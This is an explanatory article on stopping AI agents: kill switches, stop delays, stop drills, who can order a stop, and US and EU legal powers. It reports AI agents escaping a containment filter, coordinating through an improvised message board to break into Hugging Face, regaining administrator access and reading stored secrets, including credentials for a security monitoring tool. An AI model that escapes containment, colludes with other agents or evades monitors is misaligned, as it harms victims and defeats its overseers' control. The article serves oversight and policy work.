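Other companies sell or build stops called "kill switches". The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* names CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Nvidia among the developers. It is hard to tell from the name which stopping point a product uses or whether a person has to operate it.

Okta, which manages logins and access for companies, has a kill switch that works on credentials. To use it, an administrator must disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorisation server that issues its tokens, which are temporary passes that a program shows to a service. Suspicious behaviour and broken policies do not trigger the switch automatically, so the delay in stopping an agent includes the time an administrator takes to notice the problem and complete all three steps.

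The switch stops the agent from obtaining new tokens. A token the agent already holds may remain usable until it expires, unless the receiving service checks whether it has been revoked. If tokens last an hour and the agent received one five minutes before the stop, it could have access for another 55 minutes. A company can shorten this gap by issuing tokens that last only a few minutes, but this requires more frequent requests to the authorisation server. Even then, the agent's loop keeps running and can take any action that doesn't require a token.

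### Measuring the whole delay

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. Before that, somebody or something has to notice the problem and decide to act, so the whole delay is

*T = detection + decision + delivery of the order + enforcement*.

The early terms can be far larger than the last one. On 20 September 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its research models got around a filter meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

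The total delay was therefore up to 168 minutes, including 150 minutes after a person had acknowledged the alert. If the alert itself had triggered a working 35-second stop, the delay would have been less than 16 minutes. A better detector could not have prevented the 150-minute delay, because the fault lay between the alert and the stop.

Even a 15-minute delay is too long for a tree that doubles every ten seconds, because the tree can double 90 times before the stop arrives. Until then, fixed caps on spawning and spending have to contain it.

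### Stop drills

A stop drill triggers a stop order on an agent tree built for the test and measures what happens. It has to begin with the behaviour that should raise the alarm. A drill that started by sending a stop order directly to the enforcement system could have passed on 19 September, because it would have skipped the connection that failed the next day.

The test tree should contain the cases that ordinary stops miss. For the example, the developer could prepare:

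- an agent that hangs in a tool call and cannot read messages
- a job waiting in a queue, and a trigger that would start another
- a command running in the background, and an agent started through the shell
- a parent that requests a child at the moment of the stop
- an upload to a dummy server that takes long enough for the stop to interrupt it

Every agent and script in the tree contacts the dummy server once a second, and the server logs each contact. The developer can treat the stop as complete when the contacts end, whatever the framework has reported. If the framework reports success after five seconds but the server still receives contacts after 60, something is still running, and the developer can identify it from the log. The developer should then restart the machine and watch the log for another hour, in case a supervisor, a queue or a recovery feature starts the tree again.

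Some drills should disable part of the stopping system. One drill could take down the authorisation service to check that the engines refuse requests as intended. Another could have the person on call not answer, to check whether the order goes to somebody else or the run stops by itself. The drills are also worth repeating after each upgrade of the framework.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. If a stop fails with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. After 20 successes in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300. At one drill a week, that would take almost six years, so most drills have to run automatically, with a person answering the alert in only some of them.

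## People, companies and governments that may order a stop

A developer who runs agents on one machine can end their loops, kill their processes and revoke their keys. When a company uses agents, these powers are often split among several organisations, each of which can stop only the part it controls. For example, the company may rent the agent framework as a service from a vendor, which may buy model output from a third company.

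| Party | What it can stop | What it usually can't reach |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| User | A run that the user started | Runs that colleagues or triggers started |
| Deploying company | Its employees' accounts and access to its own systems | The vendor's servers and the model |
| Framework operator | Agent loops on its service, for one customer or all | Scripts on a customer's own machines |
| Model provider | Model access for a key, an account or everyone | Commands already running, and agents that can switch to another model |
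| Outside service that the agents use | Access to that service | The agents themselves |
| Government | Whatever the law lets it order a company to stop | Systems that no company under its jurisdiction controls |

### One agent tree and three companies

Suppose a retailer uses the example tree to prepare a new version of its online shop. The tree runs on a vendor's platform, which uses a separate provider's model. B has started a script on the retailer's own server to test price changes, but by mistake the script is changing prices in the live shop. An employee notices at two in the morning.

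| Stop | The four agents | The price script | Other customers of the platform |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| The employee stops the run | End, if the stop cascades | Keeps running | Unaffected |
| The retailer revokes the database password | Keep running | Fails the next time it has to log in | Unaffected |
| The retailer shuts down its server | Keep running | Ends | Unaffected |
| The vendor suspends the retailer's account | End | Keeps running | Unaffected |
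| The provider blocks the vendor's key | Can't choose further actions, unless the platform switches to another model | Keeps running | Lose the model too, if the vendor uses one key for everyone |

The employee needs two of these stops, one for the agents and one for the script. If the retailer only revokes the password, B may treat the failed login as an obstacle and look for another password.

The provider's stop is the least precise because the provider may not know which requests come from the retailer. The vendor could solve this by attaching an identifier for the customer and the run to every request, like the job IDs in OpenAI's Control Room.

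The companies also have to agree on who may give the order. The vendor's night staff can suspend the retailer's account, but they may hesitate if they can't identify the caller. The retailer can avoid this delay by telling the vendor in advance whose orders to follow.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

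Unlike the retailer, OpenAI controlled the agents, the model and the servers they ran on, so it could have stopped them without another company's help. It began stopping them on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. The table lists the main points at which somebody had information that could have led to a stop, mostly based on OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
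| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious network scans to an ExploitGym run and saw that it was using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared software server | OpenAI took the server offline and replaced it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
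| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder | It cut off the intruder's access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face published its disclosure | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC reported unusual activity on OpenAI's servers | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies compared stolen credentials | OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely source and blocked the evaluation |

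The decision of 27 June stands out because the people on call knew about the message board and could have recommended a stop. Stopping that run alone would not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI launched new runs on 7 July. But it might have led somebody to ask, before approving those runs, why supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

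In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed an intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. It could remove the agents from its own systems but could not end their loops. Hugging Face closed the vulnerable paths, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to lock the agents out of a customer's environment they had taken over.

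OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until three days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials discovered in OpenAI's own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Each company had part of the explanation, and a shared list of stolen credentials might have helped them make the connection sooner.

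### Stopping a group without a root

OpenAI's researchers had launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and those that found the message board organised themselves there. Because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not one agent tree, a cascade stop on any one of them would have ended at most that agent and its descendants.

Stopping the leaders would probably not have been enough either. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board ended at the same time, including the attack's leading coordinators. METR doesn't know the cause but suspects that an outside process killed them. Activity dropped sharply, but some remaining agents kept trying to use Hugging Face's systems until the company locked them out the next day. This is only a rough test of removing the leaders, because many ordinary agents ended with them and the attack had produced little that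 the agents could use.

Material on the shared server also outlasted the agents that put it there. One agent running low on budget passed its notes to a new agent that had far more. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping such a group therefore has to include its shared storage. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

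The first action against the runs came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the responsible family of models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI had to shut down one more version that they had missed. Even a company that owns a model needs a complete list of where it runs to stop it completely.

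In June, the people on call needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if a monitor raises a severe alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It also plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate with hindsight, and an alert doesn't always lead to a prompt stop. In the September incident described earlier, a person acknowledged the alert within minutes but the run continued for hours.

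Most of the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI. METR's team spent six days at the company and did not examine its response to the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. To read the transcripts, METR also relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

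### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US government already had some influence over the release of new models, but a power to stop systems already in use would go further. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order allowing the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced systems before their release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation* mentions temporary government restrictions on the release of Anthropic models.

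Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a power in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). They introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. In an interview on 6 August, described in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu was still calling for Congress to pass it.

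The details below come from the U.S. House of Representatives draft that Lieu's office published, dated 13 July. The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. A company falls under it if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An order would work as follows:

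1. The company must already be able to stop the system's output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.
2. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
3. The Secretary orders a proportionate response, and the company carries it out as soon as practicable. It also preserves the model and its records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has complied.
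4. The government checks compliance, for instance through an audit or an inspection.
5. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and may go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

A covered incident can be interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It can also be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A company that defies an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

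It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the July attack. The model that carried out most of the attack was for internal research only, but it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The duty to maintain a shutdown capability applies to any covered system of a covered company, so it could cover an internal model. But the definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were in a test when they attacked. The government could argue that the test ended when they entered another company's systems, but the draft doesn't settle this.

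Even with clear authority, the government would probably not have stopped this attack. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents were involved, and the draft would give it 15 days from then to report the incident. An order could have sped up the shutdown of the remaining models, but the attack had ended a week earlier.

The bill names systems, accounts, users and patterns of use, but not subagents. As with Control Room, stopping a model's output would cut off the subagents that depend on it, but would not end their scripts or affect subagents running on another company's model. In the retailer's case, the order would go to the model provider, or to the platform vendor if the vendor earned enough from the model to qualify. The retailer would fall outside the bill because it doesn't offer the model to others, so the price script would keep running unless the retailer acted.

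### European stop requirements

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people the power to stop high-risk AI systems they use, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can use a stop button or a similar procedure to halt them in a safe state.

This requirement doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

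Article 14 doesn't mention subagents either, but it may apply to them more directly than the American bill does. If a recruitment system consists of a root agent and four subagents, a button that stops only the root agent leaves part of the system running, which would be hard to describe as a halt in a safe state. The example tree would probably not be high-risk, since the law doesn't list preparing software for release as a high-risk use.

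Under Article 93, the European Commission may also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power suits a model that is unsafe in general, but it is a poor way to stop one agent tree because a withdrawal affects every customer and the Commission may first hold discussions with the provider.

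### Arguments over a legal power to stop

Brad Carson, who leads a group supporting the American bill, argues in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that nobody should deploy an advanced model without a reliable off switch. In *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, another supporter, Mark Beall, compares control systems to the brakes that let cars go fast.

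Incentives are another argument for letting governments order a stop. A company that stops its own agents loses work and perhaps revenue, while the harm from letting them continue may fall on somebody else. In July, Hugging Face suffered the attack, but only OpenAI could end the runs. A government could order a stop if a company in OpenAI's position refused. However, OpenAI failed to recognise what its agents were doing rather than refusing to stop them, so the incident supports duties to monitor and report more strongly than it supports a power to give orders.

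Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a policy research group, makes a similar point about speed. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, which would create a false baseline of safety. The objection about speed applies less to the duty to build a working stop than to the orders, because the company could use the stop without waiting for the government. The objection about minimum compliance depends on the standard, since a rule that companies pass realistic stop drills would be harder to satisfy without making their systems safer than a rule that they have a switch.

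Reason also raises the concern that the bill is a hasty reaction to one incident. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the sponsors wrote at least that version before the disclosure.

A stop can also disrupt services that have no fault. Suppose a real fault in the retailer's tree would cause $1 million in harm, and an unnecessary stop costs a customer $500. Stopping only the retailer's run is worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeds about 0.05%. If the provider can only block the whole platform, and the platform has 400 customers, the other 399 lose a total of $199,500 whether or not the retailer's tree has a fault. Blocking the platform is then worthwhile only if the chance of a fault exceeds about 20%. To limit such harm, the draft includes a request that the Secretary consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving services to an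 earlier version, and the risk to critical infrastructure. The milder steps help only if companies build and test them before an emergency.

Defenders may depend on the same models. Hugging Face investigated the attack largely with AI, and eSecurity Planet reports that the company advises keeping an internal model for such work. If the government shut down a hosted model that a victim relied on, the victim could lose its tools in the middle of an attack.

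A government could also misuse this power to punish a company it dislikes. Nearly any serious error by an agent might count as pursuing an unintended goal, and the Secretary both decides whether an incident has occurred and hears the first appeal. Orders do have to be proportionate, the Secretary must report them to Congress, and a court can review them. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* adds that officials would get no direct access to a company's servers, so nobody could shut down a model by stealing a government password. But the draft sets no expiry date for orders, and a company could lose months of business before a court decides. Requiring a court to confirm each order within a few days would reduce this risk without delaying the initial stop.

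Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies run one system. The vendor may wait for the provider to act, while the provider assumes that the retailer has approved what its agents are doing. A law could require each company to name a person who can order a stop at any hour. It could also let an order go to several companies at once, since one company may control the agents and another their scripts.

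Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it on their own or rented machines even after the developer shuts down its service. Lieu's call for urgency on 6 August referred to closed-weight models, which developers keep on servers they control. If a downloaded model runs on rented servers, the company renting them out may be the only one that can end the agents. Under the draft, that company would not have to maintain a stop unless it also offered a covered model and earned enough from it. Other services could still refuse the agents access, as Hugging Face did.
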